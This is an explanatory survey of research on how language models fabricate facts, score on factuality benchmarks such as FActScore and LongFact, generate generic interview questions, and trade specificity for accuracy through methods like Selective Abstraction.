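Models were usually better at doubting a term when the question raised doubt about it. A question about when something happened assumes that it did, and models often accepted that assumption. When asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 12B answered North Tarrytown, New York, and gave a second name for the disaster.

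Asking what a term means leaves a model more freedom than asking when it originated, yet questions about meaning drew the most fabrications from 11 of the 13 models and settings in the comparison of terms. This complicates the idea that narrow questions cause fabrication. *PhantomBench* suggests that a looser question allows more plausible answers. A model can also piece together a definition, but not a date, from the parts of a term such as "levamisole dermatitis". The pattern was less consistent for invented names of events, works and places, where questions about place drew the most fabrications about as often as questions about meaning did.

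Larger models were not always more cautious. Llama 3.3 70B explained the meaning of 51% of the invented terms, about twice the share for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the most cautious models also abstained more often on common, real things, so they did well partly because they were generally more ready to decline. Of 64 abstentions that the researchers read closely, 11 included false or invented information about something related.

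The researchers tested whether invented things can stand in for rare ones by asking the same questions about real terms and names, some appearing at most 15 times in the document collection and others at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type, and terms or names, abstention rates for invented things had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare things and 0.31 with those for common things. Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare things, for instance by expressing uncertainty or suggesting that the user had made a typo.

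A correlation of 0.78 is strong, but it leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained. The correlation also covers only how often models abstain. A model that answers a question about a rare but real disease may be right, so the fabrication rates for invented terms are not error rates for rare ones. Web search helps in many of these cases, since finding nothing is a warning. It may help less with rare terms, because a search can return a few pages that don't settle the question.

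### Dates, relations, quantities and places

Models are less accurate on some kinds of fact than others, even on subjects that have entries in large reference works. *FactNet* turned 2,000 facts from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, into questions such as "When was Albert Einstein born?" The facts were split equally among dates, quantities, places, and relations between people or organisations.

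| Type of fact | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and periods | 34.2% | 2.4% |
| Relations | 31.7% | 2.5% |
| Quantities | 16.5% | 2.6% |
| Places | 12.8% | 2.4% |

On the English questions, GPT-4o was almost three times as likely to be wrong about a date as about a place. It declined to answer both kinds of question equally often, so a user would get no extra warning on the questions about dates.

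Many of the wrong answers were close to something true. In 34% of them the model confused related people or things with similar names, and in 28% it gave the date of a related fact, such as a date of death instead of a date of birth. Another 24% had the right unit but the wrong number. Only 14% had no clear source of confusion.

The comparison does not control for rarity, so the error rate on dates may be high partly because fewer texts mention them. There are also far more plausible birthdays than countries of birth, so a lucky guess is less likely. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer errors of every type. The order of the four types may also have changed.

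### Famous names and mistaken associations

If models are most accurate on common subjects, they might also favour famous names when they are uncertain. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with pairs of similar scientists. For each pair, they wrote a short biography that fitted both scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. In a simplified example, the model has to choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein was the physicist and university teacher who did not formulate special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but a model that links relativity strongly with Einstein may choose Einstein despite the "not".

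The full test had 2,925 questions and covered four model families, each at two levels of reasoning. When the prompt included only the two names and the description, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. When it also included a profile of each scientist, the highest error rate was 3.4%, and six of the eight setups had no errors.

The models could often recall the facts they needed. Hu and colleagues asked separately about the deciding fact for each scientist in a pair. With low reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but it still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those pairs. These mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. With high reasoning, its overall error rate fell from 23.9% to 6.2%, so it could often use the same facts when it reasoned for longer. Gemini's error rate was already low and rose slightly with more reasoning, but Gemini had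 also helped to write the questions, so its results are hard to compare with the others.

Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame by the views, length and external links of their Wikipedia page. In all eight setups, errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would produce. GPT-5.2, with high reasoning, was wrong on 8.2% of these questions and on 13.5% of the others. Errors were also less common when either scientist was among the most famous 1%.

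This result counts against a bias towards famous names, but it fits well with the older findings on rarity. The deciding fact rules out the wrong scientist, and a model is more likely to know such a fact about a famous scientist like Einstein than about an obscure chemist.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors come from strong associations between a person and an institution, award, role or field, which can outweigh the deciding fact in the question. This would explain how a model can have learned both facts and still choose wrongly. However, they inferred this from the pattern of errors and did not measure how often each scientist appears with each institution or award in the training text, which the companies do not publish.

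## Checking long answers claim by claim

Researchers score each claim in a long answer separately, because even a single sentence often mixes true and false statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues found in *FActScore* (2023) that biographies written by ChatGPT averaged 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and that about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces.

### From a paragraph to a score

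Suppose a chatbot writes, "Varnholt, a hydrologist, has run the flood agency since 2014." If a source supports her profession and post but not the date, two of the three claims are supported, and the sentence's factual precision is 67%.

Min and colleagues applied this method to biographies of 183 people, using the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name. A language model drafted the list of claims and annotators corrected it. Other annotators then looked up each claim in the English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, unsupported or irrelevant, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Factual precision, the share of claims marked as supported, was 42% for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, 58% for ChatGPT, and 71% for Perplexity, which searched the web. Irrelevant claims counted against the models, and ChatGPT would have scored about 65% without them.

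The scores depended heavily on how well known the person was. The share of ChatGPT's claims that were supported fell from 80% for the people who appear most often in training text to 16% for the rarest, even though the prompt let it choose which facts to mention. Perplexity's share also fell, by about half, despite being able to search.

To avoid the cost of annotators, Min and colleagues built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a model judge each claim. Its best estimates of the overall scores were within two percentage points of the human ones. But relying on one Wikipedia page per person makes some true claims look false. For example, annotators marked a claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* as unsupported because his page did not mention it, although the newspaper's page did.

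In 2024, Jerry Wei and other researchers released the LongFact prompts and a checker called SAFE. SAFE rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "the film" with the film's title. It then drops claims that are irrelevant to the prompt, runs several Google searches on each remaining claim, and checks whether the results support it.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, compared both checkers with their own, called BAFE, on 786 claims from biographies. BAFE tries Wikipedia first and searches Google only for claims that Wikipedia does not support. Three people with full internet access supplied the reference judgments.

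| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

Even the best checker disagreed with people on about one claim in ten. Search results also change over time, which makes old scores hard to reproduce. For this reason, *IUQ* (2026) used only 50 LongFact prompts whose subjects have Wikipedia pages, and checked the answers against those pages instead of Google results.

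### Precision, recall and F1@K

A model could get a very high factual precision by stating only the one fact it is surest of, as Huang and Chen point out in *FACTALIGN* (2024). LongFact's main score, F1@K, therefore also takes into account how much correct information an answer contains. K is the number of supported claims that the researchers think a reader would want. *FactCorrector* (2026) gives the formulas:

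- Precision = supported claims ÷ all claims
- Recall = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer makes 50 claims, a source supports 45 of them, and K is 64. Precision is 45/50, or 0.90, and recall is 45/64, or 0.70, so F1@64 is 0.79. An answer with only ten claims, all of them correct, has a precision of 1.00 but a recall of 0.16, so its F1@64 is 0.27.

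The score depends heavily on K. The 50-claim answer scores 0.95 with K set at 32, as in the long-answer test by Bang and colleagues, but 0.60 with Huang and Chen's K of 100. *VeriFact* (2025) criticises using one fixed K for every question, since some questions need far more facts than others.

This kind of recall also gives every supported claim, however minor, the same credit. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary I of England that was largely accurate but left out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. More true details about her childhood would have raised its F1@K without filling that gap. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead compares an answer with a list of relevant facts from documents retrieved for that question, so leaving out an important fact lowers the score.

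### Concepts, objects and biographies

LongFact has 2,280 prompts across 38 topics. Some ask about concepts and others about objects, which include people and places. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports results for both kinds of prompt and for the FActScore biographies. The table shows the percentage of claims that were wrong when the models could not search the web.

| Model | Concepts | Objects | Biographies |
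|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.7% | 1.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.0% | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.1% | 1.8% | 10.9% |
| o3 | 5.2% | 6.8% | 23.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 8.9% | 38.7% |

All seven models had their lowest error rate on concepts and their highest on biographies, with objects in between. GPT-5's error rate was only 0.2 percentage points higher on objects than on concepts, but o4-mini was wrong about three times as often on objects as on concepts. All the requests were broad, so the comparison shows the effect of changing the subject rather than of asking for a specific fact. Particular people and places usually appear less often in training text than general concepts do, and biographies contain many dates and names.

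The smallest differences between the published error rates may not mean much. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that o3 listed the claims in each answer and checked them online in batches of ten. In a separate test on typical ChatGPT requests, people agreed with OpenAI's automatic grader on only 75% of claims, although OpenAI found that the grader was often right when they disagreed. The error rates also don't reward a model for saying more, so a model could lower its rate by writing shorter or more cautious answers.

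Web search nearly removed the gap between GPT-5's error rates on biographies and on other topics. With browsing on, its error rates were 0.7% for concepts, 0.8% for objects and 1.0% for biographies, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. This suggests that most of its extra errors on biographies came from facts it had not learned well, since looking the facts up prevented them.

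### Why overviews score well

A model writing an overview can stick to the facts it recalls most reliably, whereas a specific question can be about any fact. This difference can produce a large gap in accuracy even if the model's knowledge stays the same.

Suppose there are 100 facts about a subject, and a model knows 60 of them. If it writes an overview using the 20 it is most sure of, every claim will be correct. If a user asks about one of the 100 facts at random, the model has a 60% chance of knowing the answer. But a user who has just read the overview is more likely to ask about something the overview left out. The model knows 40 of those 80 facts, so its chance of knowing the answer falls to 50%.

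The table repeats the calculation for subjects the model has learned less about. The calculation assumes that the overview always contains 20 facts, and that the model invents the rest if it has learned fewer than 20.

| Facts known, of 100 | Overview correct | Random fact known | Omitted fact known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| 30 | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| 15 | 75% | 15% | 0% |

The first two overviews are equally accurate, although the model knows twice as much about one subject as the other. A good overview is therefore weak evidence that the model can answer follow-up questions. In the last row, the model knows fewer than 20 facts, so even the overview contains errors. The same thing may have happened in ChatGPT's biographies of the rarest people.

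The argument depends on the model tending to include the facts it is most likely to get right. If its 20 facts were a random sample of all 100, the overview in the first row would be only 60% correct on average. This tendency can arise without deliberate selection because facts that appear often in training text, such as a person's nationality or profession, are more likely both to come up in an answer and to be right.

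Zhao and colleagues tested this idea by asking GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. Factual precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. If the number of claims grew in proportion to the length, the additional 400 words had an error rate of about 10.5%, nearly twice that of the first 100. Accuracy fell less for descriptions of other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

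Zhao and colleagues also tested whether longer answers are less accurate because early mistakes lead to later ones. They put errors into the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue from there. Precision in the rest of the biography was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original opening, so the early errors did not spread. A 200-word section on a person's career was about equally accurate whether the section before it was short or long, so the length of the preceding text did not explain the lower accuracy either.

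Running out of reliable facts did lower precision. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on a single part of a person's life with 400 words split between two parts, balancing the requests so that each part received the same total number of words. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% when each answer covered one part and 88.3% when it covered both. The other pairings showed gains of two to three points. The effects are modest, and the experiment covered only GPT-4o, but the results support the explanation that the model uses its more reliable facts first.

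OpenAI's results are also consistent with this. GPT-5 answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and o3 answered 54%, so the test shows almost no gain in factual knowledge. But in long answers, GPT-5's error rate was about a fifth of o3's on concepts and about an eighth on biographies. GPT-5 may have improved mainly by leaving out doubtful facts. On SimpleQA it could do this only by abstaining, and it abstained on about 5% of questions and answered 40% wrongly. However, SimpleQA questions are unusually hard, so the test could have missed gains in knowledge of more ordinary facts.

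### Where errors appear in biographies

Biographies are usually most reliable at the start. In the same study of GPT-4o, 97% of the claims in the first sentence had support, compared with 91% of those in the rest. Min and colleagues had also found that precision fell towards the end of biographies by older models.

Errors also become more common towards the end of a sentence. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, created a dataset called HalluEntity by labelling 157 of ChatGPT's 2023 biographies phrase by phrase. For example, in "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia," they marked the date as correct and the place as false. The hallucination rate was 9% in the first six words of a sentence, 25% in the middle, and 36% in the last six words.

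This probably has more to do with the content of each part of the sentence than with its position. Sentences in a biography often begin with the person's name or a pronoun and end with new information, such as a place, date or award. The user already supplied the name, and Yeh and colleagues counted neutral words such as "he" as correct.

The kinds of words that were wrong fit this explanation. The hallucination rate was 18% for words outside named entities and often above 30% for named entities such as places and organisations. Numbers were wrong 36% of the time. People's names were an exception at 13%, probably because the prompt had named the subject of the biography. These percentages are out of date, since current models make far fewer errors than ChatGPT did in 2023, but the details at the ends of sentences are still a good place to start when checking a biography.

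### The same fact in a short and a long answer

If long answers are more accurate only because the model chooses the facts, the advantage should disappear when the user chooses them. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested this in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They used 600 subjects, half from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed. A language model wrote five factual questions about each subject from its Wikipedia article, and the researchers checked the questions and corrected faulty ones. They then asked the questions both separately and together in a single request.

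Almost all of the 16 models were more accurate when the questions came separately. Most scored between 30% and 50% in both formats. On roughly three quarters of the facts, a model was either right in both formats or wrong in both, and every model was wrong in both more often than it was right in both. This suggests that most errors came from missing knowledge, but some came from failing to use a fact that the model could recall when asked for it alone.

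In the combined requests, accuracy fell steadily from 51% on the first fact to 30% on the fifth. Some of this drop may have occurred because the later questions tended to cover more obscure details.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that correct answers tended to follow correct answers, and wrong ones to follow wrong ones. After four correct answers in a row, a model got the next one right 57% of the time. They describe this as successes and errors reinforcing themselves. But a run of correct answers is also a sign that the subject is well known, and half of the subjects were obscure. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which early errors had little effect on the rest of the biography, tests this idea more directly and supports it less.

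The comparison used small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, so leading models would probably score higher in both formats. Still, the result supports the argument about choice, because longer answers were no more accurate, and usually slightly less accurate, when the request fixed the facts in advance.

### Errors that claim checkers miss

An overview can also mislead without containing a wrong name, date or number. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about efforts to ban TikTok in the United States. They asked five questions, from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases. Of the 40 replies, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM, which cites passages from the documents.

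Most of the errors were unsupported interpretations. The models described articles as "written for a general audience" without evidence in the documents. They also presented opinions as facts, including a senator's view of TikTok's dangers. The models invented some quotations, but made-up names and numbers were not the main problem. Having the documents may have prevented many errors of that kind.

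Specific questions still led to errors more often. ChatGPT and Gemini made errors in all five of their replies to the most specific question, but in only five of their other 20 replies. The sample was small, the documents covered a single topic, and one person judged all the replies, so the study is better evidence of the types of error than of their frequency.

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) found a similar problem in 4,900 summaries by ten models. Most of the models produced broader conclusions than the original texts, and their summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation compared with summaries written by people. For example, if a new forecasting method gave earlier warnings on three rivers during one wet winter, a summary might state that the method "gives earlier warnings".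 The study provides some basis for that statement, but the reader can no longer tell how limited the evidence is.

Splitting an answer into claims can hide overstatement and misattribution. A checker that sees only "TikTok is dangerous" may find many web pages that agree and mark the claim as supported, even though the document attributed it to one senator. Min and colleagues designed FActScore for biographies and warn that it does not suit debatable or nuanced claims. *VeriFact* adds that claim checkers often miss facts that extend over several sentences, so they may separate a finding from the sentence that limits it. If the model leaves out the limitation, factual precision doesn't fall, because there is no false claim to count. OpenAI's error rate of 1% on concept prompts is therefore weak evidence of how often the answers overstate or misattribute something.

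Models also miss many errors that are more concrete. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed names, numbers and other details in factual texts and asked 14 models to tell the altered texts from accurate ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 84%, but most of the others scored between 50% and 70%, where guessing would score 50%. Nearly all were considerably worse at finding and correcting the exact error.

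Readers can look up the year Varnholt took over the agency, but they have to read a study to discover that a summary has overstated it. Hagar and colleagues suggest that readers catch a wrong name or date more easily than an unsupported interpretation, because the interpretation seems believable and fits the story they expect. The researchers advise journalists to check who made each claim and whether the document argues the point or only mentions the subject.

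## Generic questions and vague answers

A claim checker would find no errors in the five interview questions the chatbot suggested for Varnholt, or in the reply that she took over "after many years in water management". But the questions aren't specific to her, and the reply doesn't give the year she took over.

### Swapping the name

A simple test for this failure is to substitute someone else's name and see whether the text still works. All five of the chatbot's questions would still work, but "Why did your agency start publishing its failed forecasts?" would make no sense to a heart surgeon or to most other hydrologists.

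It helps to swap the job and employer as well as the name, because a question like "What is the hardest part of running a flood agency?" looks tailored, but anyone could produce it by filling in a blank. Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) made this distinction in *LLMREI* when they sorted the questions that GPT-4o asked in 33 interviews about planned software. They separated stock questions, stock questions with a detail such as the project's name filled in, and questions that built on the interviewee's answers or added a new idea.

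A question can pass the test and still rest on a fabrication, as the one about Varnholt's agency does if the agency never published its failed forecasts. A model that has learned little about her can therefore go wrong by asking what it could ask anyone or by asking about events that never happened.

### Counting how many people a statement fits

The swap test gives only a yes or a no. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure specificity on a scale by estimating how many people or things a claim would be true of:

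Specificity = 1 − log(number the claim fits) ÷ log(number of that kind in total)

A claim's score ranges from 0 if it fits everyone to 1 if it fits only one person. Wikidata had entries for 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Alan Turing was born in London" therefore scores 0.39, while "Alan Turing was born in England" scores 0.28.

The same formula works for dates. Suppose a database lists 12 million people, and 600,000 of them were born in the 1940s, spread evenly over the decade.

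| Claim | People it fits | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Born in the 1940s | 600,000 | 0.18 |
| Born in 1944 | 60,000 | 0.33 |
| Born in May 1944 | 5,000 | 0.48 |
| Born on 3 May 1944 | 164 | 0.69 |

The score measures how far a claim narrows down who the person could be, not how useful the claim is. An exact birthday scores high, but a journalist preparing to meet Varnholt would rather know which floods she dealt with. The counts are also rough, because Wikidata covers mostly notable people and lacks many of their details.

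Another approach is to compare a model's answer with other models' answers to the same request. *WILDCHAT-50M* (2025) treats high similarity as a sign that an answer is generic, and reports that larger models tended to give more similar answers. The measure makes some sense for open requests such as interview questions, but it fails for factual ones, since models that all give the right year for Varnholt's appointment will match even though their answers are specific.

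### Questions from models and from journalists

Spangher, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *NewsInterview*, collected more than 40,000 one-to-one interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. They showed Llama 3.1 70B the beginning of an interview and had it write the next question. GPT-4o judged whether this matched the question the interviewer had asked. A former professional journalist did the same task. The table shows how often the model's and the former journalist's questions matched the originals.

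| Match with the original question | Model | Model with an outline of the interview's goals | Former journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sought | 4.4% | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| Motivation | 4.7% | 4.1% | 35.4% |
| Style | 11.9% | 9.6% | 40.2% |
| Role in the interview | 36.2% | 36.2% | 54.5% |
| Fit with the context | 53.0% | 46.6% | 60.3% |

The model came closest to the former journalist on context, so it had kept track of the conversation. It did much worse on the purpose of the question. Most moments in an interview allow several good questions, so a mismatch with the original doesn't prove that a question is bad. Even the former journalist sought the same information as the original question only 17.5% of the time. But the former journalist's motivation matched the original more than seven times as often as the model's did.

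The model also asked more opinion questions than the journalists did, such as "What do you think will happen?", and more broadening questions, such as "How does this fit into the broader trend?" Both examples would work in almost any interview. The model asked more of these kinds of questions as the interviews went on, while the journalists did not. About 9% of the journalists' utterances acknowledged what the source had just said, and almost none of the model's did.

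The model worded its questions generically and also asked more follow-up questions than the journalists did. A follow-up normally depends on the previous answer. The model moved on to the next main topic less often than the journalists, even when it had an outline. Spangher and colleagues conclude that it was not planning across several turns.

To study planning directly, the researchers built a game in which one model interviews another that holds a list of facts. GPT-4o obtained 50.4% of the facts, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B obtained 42.4%. When the source gave every fact relevant to a question, GPT-4o's share rose to 84.2%. This suggests that most of the facts it missed in the full game were withheld by the source, and that its questions failed to cover only about 16% of all the facts. The game tested only models, so it doesn't show how a journalist would have done.

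### Questions in software interviews

Models do better in studies of another kind of interview, in which analysts ask future users what they need before building software. Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, had four trained interviewers ask people how they choose apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. The researchers took 20 points in these conversations and had GPT-4o write a follow-up question for each, with only the preceding turns as guidance. One group of 64 people rated the model's questions and another rated the interviewers' questions, both on a six-point scale.

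GPT-4o scored slightly higher for relevance (5.0 against 4.8), clarity (5.1 against 4.9) and informativeness (4.8 against 4.6), but none of these differences was statistically significant.

In a second experiment, Shen and colleagues guided question writing with a list of 14 common interviewer mistakes, including "ask a generic, domain-independent question". For each mistake in an original question, GPT-4o and a human analyst each wrote a replacement meant to avoid it. Raters thought GPT-4o had avoided the mistake better in 87 of 128 pairs (68%). They also scored its questions higher than the analyst's on a five-point scale for relevance (4.4 against 3.5), clarity (4.5 against 3.9) and informativeness (4.1 against 3.6).

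GPT-4o clearly outperformed the analyst, but the comparison included only one analyst, and only one person judged each pair. At most seven of the pairs concerned generic questions. The raters also guessed how informative the answer to each question would be, and nobody asked an interviewee the new questions.

The same experiment shows that people ask generic questions too. The analyst marked seven of 30 questions from the trained interviewers as generic, and GPT-4o marked ten. Both marked 27 of the 30 as vague enough to have more than one meaning.

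Korn and colleagues had GPT-4o run whole interviews about software requirements with people, mostly students, who played the owner of a hair salon or a ski resort. Participants found about as many mistakes in these interviews as an earlier study had found in interviews by trained students. With a three-sentence prompt, 40% of GPT-4o's questions were stock questions, with or without a detail filled in. With a long prompt full of interviewing advice, this rose to 57%. Interviews with the long prompt had slightly fewer mistakes, but those with the short prompt uncovered more of the requirements, up to 74% in whole or in part.

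More guidance therefore made the questions more generic in one study and better in the other, perhaps because the type of guidance differed. Shen and colleagues named one mistake to avoid when responding to one statement, whereas the long prompt gave a procedure for interviews in general. Korn and colleagues also see an advantage in stock questions, since a question that contains fewer of the interviewer's ideas is less likely to steer the answer.

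These studies do not really contradict *NewsInterview*. The main weakness in the news interviews was a failure to plan ahead, which raters can't see in a single follow-up question. *NewsInterview* also compared models with professional broadcasters, while these studies compared them with trained students or one analyst. And a model writing a follow-up can ask about something specific in the interviewee's last answer, which it couldn't do when the user simply requested five questions for Varnholt.

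Newer work has focused on testing AI interviewers. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI interviewers drew out answers comparable to those in human-led interviews, at much lower cost. Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *InterviewPlayground*, ran 15 studies with five AI interviewers and 450 people. Their measures include how well an interviewer adapts to answers and how many relevant answers fall outside the planned topics. The second measure is especially useful here because a fixed list of questions is unlikely to produce many such answers. Simulated interviews predicted the results with people well, and the average correlation across 12 measures was 0.86. However, the study ranks AI interviewers against one another, not against human interviewers.

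Some systems give the model more information. *LLMs as Science Journalists* (2026) describes a model trained to question researchers about their work. The model receives the title and opening of the researcher's paper before asking its first question.

### Why training favours typical answers

A lack of facts is one reason for generic questions. Another may be that post-training makes models favour the most typical of several acceptable answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces this partly to typicality bias, a tendency among the people who rate replies to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process.

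The researchers tested the idea on 6,874 pairs of replies. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The researchers measured how predictable each reply was using a model that had only been pretrained. People tended to rate the more predictable reply as more helpful.

*Verbalized Sampling* models a reply's rating as its real quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the pretrained model. The two estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65; zero would mean no bias. A second number, β, sets how strongly post-training holds the model to its original behaviour. Among equally good replies, post-training raises each original probability to the power γ = 1 + α/β and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

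Suppose a pretrained model has three equally good questions for Varnholt. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.3, γ is 3.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What has been your greatest challenge? | 50% | 78% |
| How has forecasting changed since you started? | 30% | 17% |
| Why does your agency publish its failed forecasts? | 20% | 5% |

The most specific question was already unlikely, and the raters' bias alone has nearly eliminated it. The calculation assumes that the three questions are equally good. If raters recognise that the most specific one is better, their preference for it can outweigh their bias towards predictable replies. Predictable replies may also be clearer, and if so, some of the apparent bias is sound judgment.

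Zhang and colleagues suggest asking a model for several answers with their probabilities instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. The method might bring back the third question above, but only if the model has learned that Varnholt's agency publishes its failed forecasts. Otherwise, the user will get a wider choice of generic questions.

It is less clear which stage of post-training reduces variety the most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes research by Liu in which training on sample replies preserved variety and training on preferences reduced it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites another study that found a major loss of variety during training on sample replies. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), that stage can leave a model with too little variety or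 too much, depending on the model and the data.

Different models also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller group were versions of "time is a weaver". Across 100 open-ended requests, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers to different requests.

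That scale exaggerates the similarity, because two answers to the same request share a topic even if they make different points. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures, including wording, layout and sentence-by-sentence content. The models' answers were similar in content but differed a good deal in wording and structure. Between 2024 and 2026, individual models became more repetitive, but different models became less alike on most of the measures that changed.

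Answers can be repetitive and still cover many themes. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), people and models answered a survey question about how drone operators should handle their data. The typical model answer covered four themes and the typical human answer only one, yet the model answers were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.535 against 0.347. People often made one particular demand, and 30% of their answers asked for data to be deleted, compared with 11% of model answers. By mentioning many themes, a model can give a fuller answer that reveals less about any one person's view.

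### Giving up detail to avoid errors

A vague factual answer is less likely to be wrong than a precise one: "born in the 1940s" is safer than "born on 3 May 1944". In 2023, Google's Bard answered a question about the James Webb Space Telescope by claiming that it took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Other telescopes had taken such pictures nearly two decades earlier. Goren and colleagues point out that the claim that the telescope "has taken pictures of exoplanets" would have been correct and still informative.

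Their method, Selective Abstraction, makes such changes after the model has written a long answer:

1. The model splits its answer into separate claims.
2. It gives each claim a confidence score.
3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less and less specific versions and scores those too.
4. A selection rule keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold. If none passes, the claim is dropped.
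5. The model joins the remaining claims into a readable text.

Suppose the answer includes "Varnholt took over the agency in 2014" with 40% confidence, and the threshold is 85%. The model might offer "between 2013 and 2016" at 70% and "in the 2010s" at 95%. The method would keep "in the 2010s". Deleting the doubtful claim, as some earlier methods do, would also remove the error, but the reader wouldn't learn the decade.

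Goren and colleagues tested five models on the FActScore biographies and on LongFact prompts about objects. They varied the threshold, measured the share of claims that were wrong, and used the specificity score above to measure how much of the original information remained. Averaged over the thresholds, error rates were lower than with deletion by a relative 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact. GPT-5.2 had the largest reduction on biographies, at 36%.

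Much of the advantage comes from the fact that making a doubtful claim vaguer keeps part of its information at lower risk. Deleting the claim loses all of its information, so a system that deletes must keep more of the other doubtful claims to retain as much information overall.

Just telling a model to match its level of detail to its confidence while writing worked less well than Selective Abstraction. When both methods retained the same amount of information, the error rate was 12 percentage points higher on biographies and 10 points higher on LongFact. Letting the model revise its doubtful claims one by one, without a series of vaguer versions, came much closer to Selective Abstraction. Selective Abstraction's advantage over this simpler method averaged only 7% to 8%, and it had no advantage for one model on biographies.

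The method depends on the confidence scores, so if a model gives 2014 a confidence of 95%, the wrong year stays in the answer. The extra steps take about as much time as having the model reason for longer. Goren and colleagues found that people and AI judges generally preferred the less detailed answers, though the strength of this preference varied between models.

### Training on claims the model recognises

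Training can produce a similar tradeoff without later editing. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared several ways of preparing training text for three small models. In the most successful method, each model wrote descriptions of people, plots or medical terms, and a simple classifier used the model's internal activity to predict which claims were true. The researchers treat these predictions as the model's beliefs. They removed the claims that were not predicted to be true and trained the model on the remaining text.

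The table shows results for Mistral 7B on biographies of people who were not in the training text. The figures for claims per answer exclude abstentions.

| Training text | Claims supported | Claims per answer | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30% | 63 | 1% |
| Wikipedia text | 55% | 10 | 27% |
| Model's text, claims kept at random | 53% | 13 | 29% |
| Model's text, checked against Wikipedia | 70% | 11 | 28% |
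| Model's text, filtered by its "beliefs" | 77% | 11 | 29% |

Training on text filtered by the model's own beliefs gave the highest share of supported claims, although that text contained more errors than the text checked against Wikipedia. But the answers shrank to a sixth of their former length. Multiplying the figures gives roughly 19 supported claims per answer before training and 8 after, so the user gets far fewer errors but also fewer facts. Keeping claims at random produced about half of the gain in factual precision, which suggests that shorter answers account for much of it.

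The claims probably also became vaguer. The researchers read about 100 biography claims that only one of the two filters kept, and those kept by the belief filter were less detailed than those kept by the Wikipedia check. Word counts supported this in most cases. The difference in detail may explain part of the belief filter's seven-point lead, since a less detailed claim is easier to get right. The study measured detail in the finished answers only by counting claims, so it can't show how much vaguer each claim was.

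### Honest and evasive vagueness

A vague answer is honest when it is as specific as the model's knowledge allows and makes clear what is missing, as in "She took over in the 2010s, but I don't know the year." Without the second clause, the user can't tell whether the model doesn't know the year or left it out for brevity. Goren and colleagues recommend telling users when a system has made an answer less specific, and they warn against treating the vaguer version as a verified fact.

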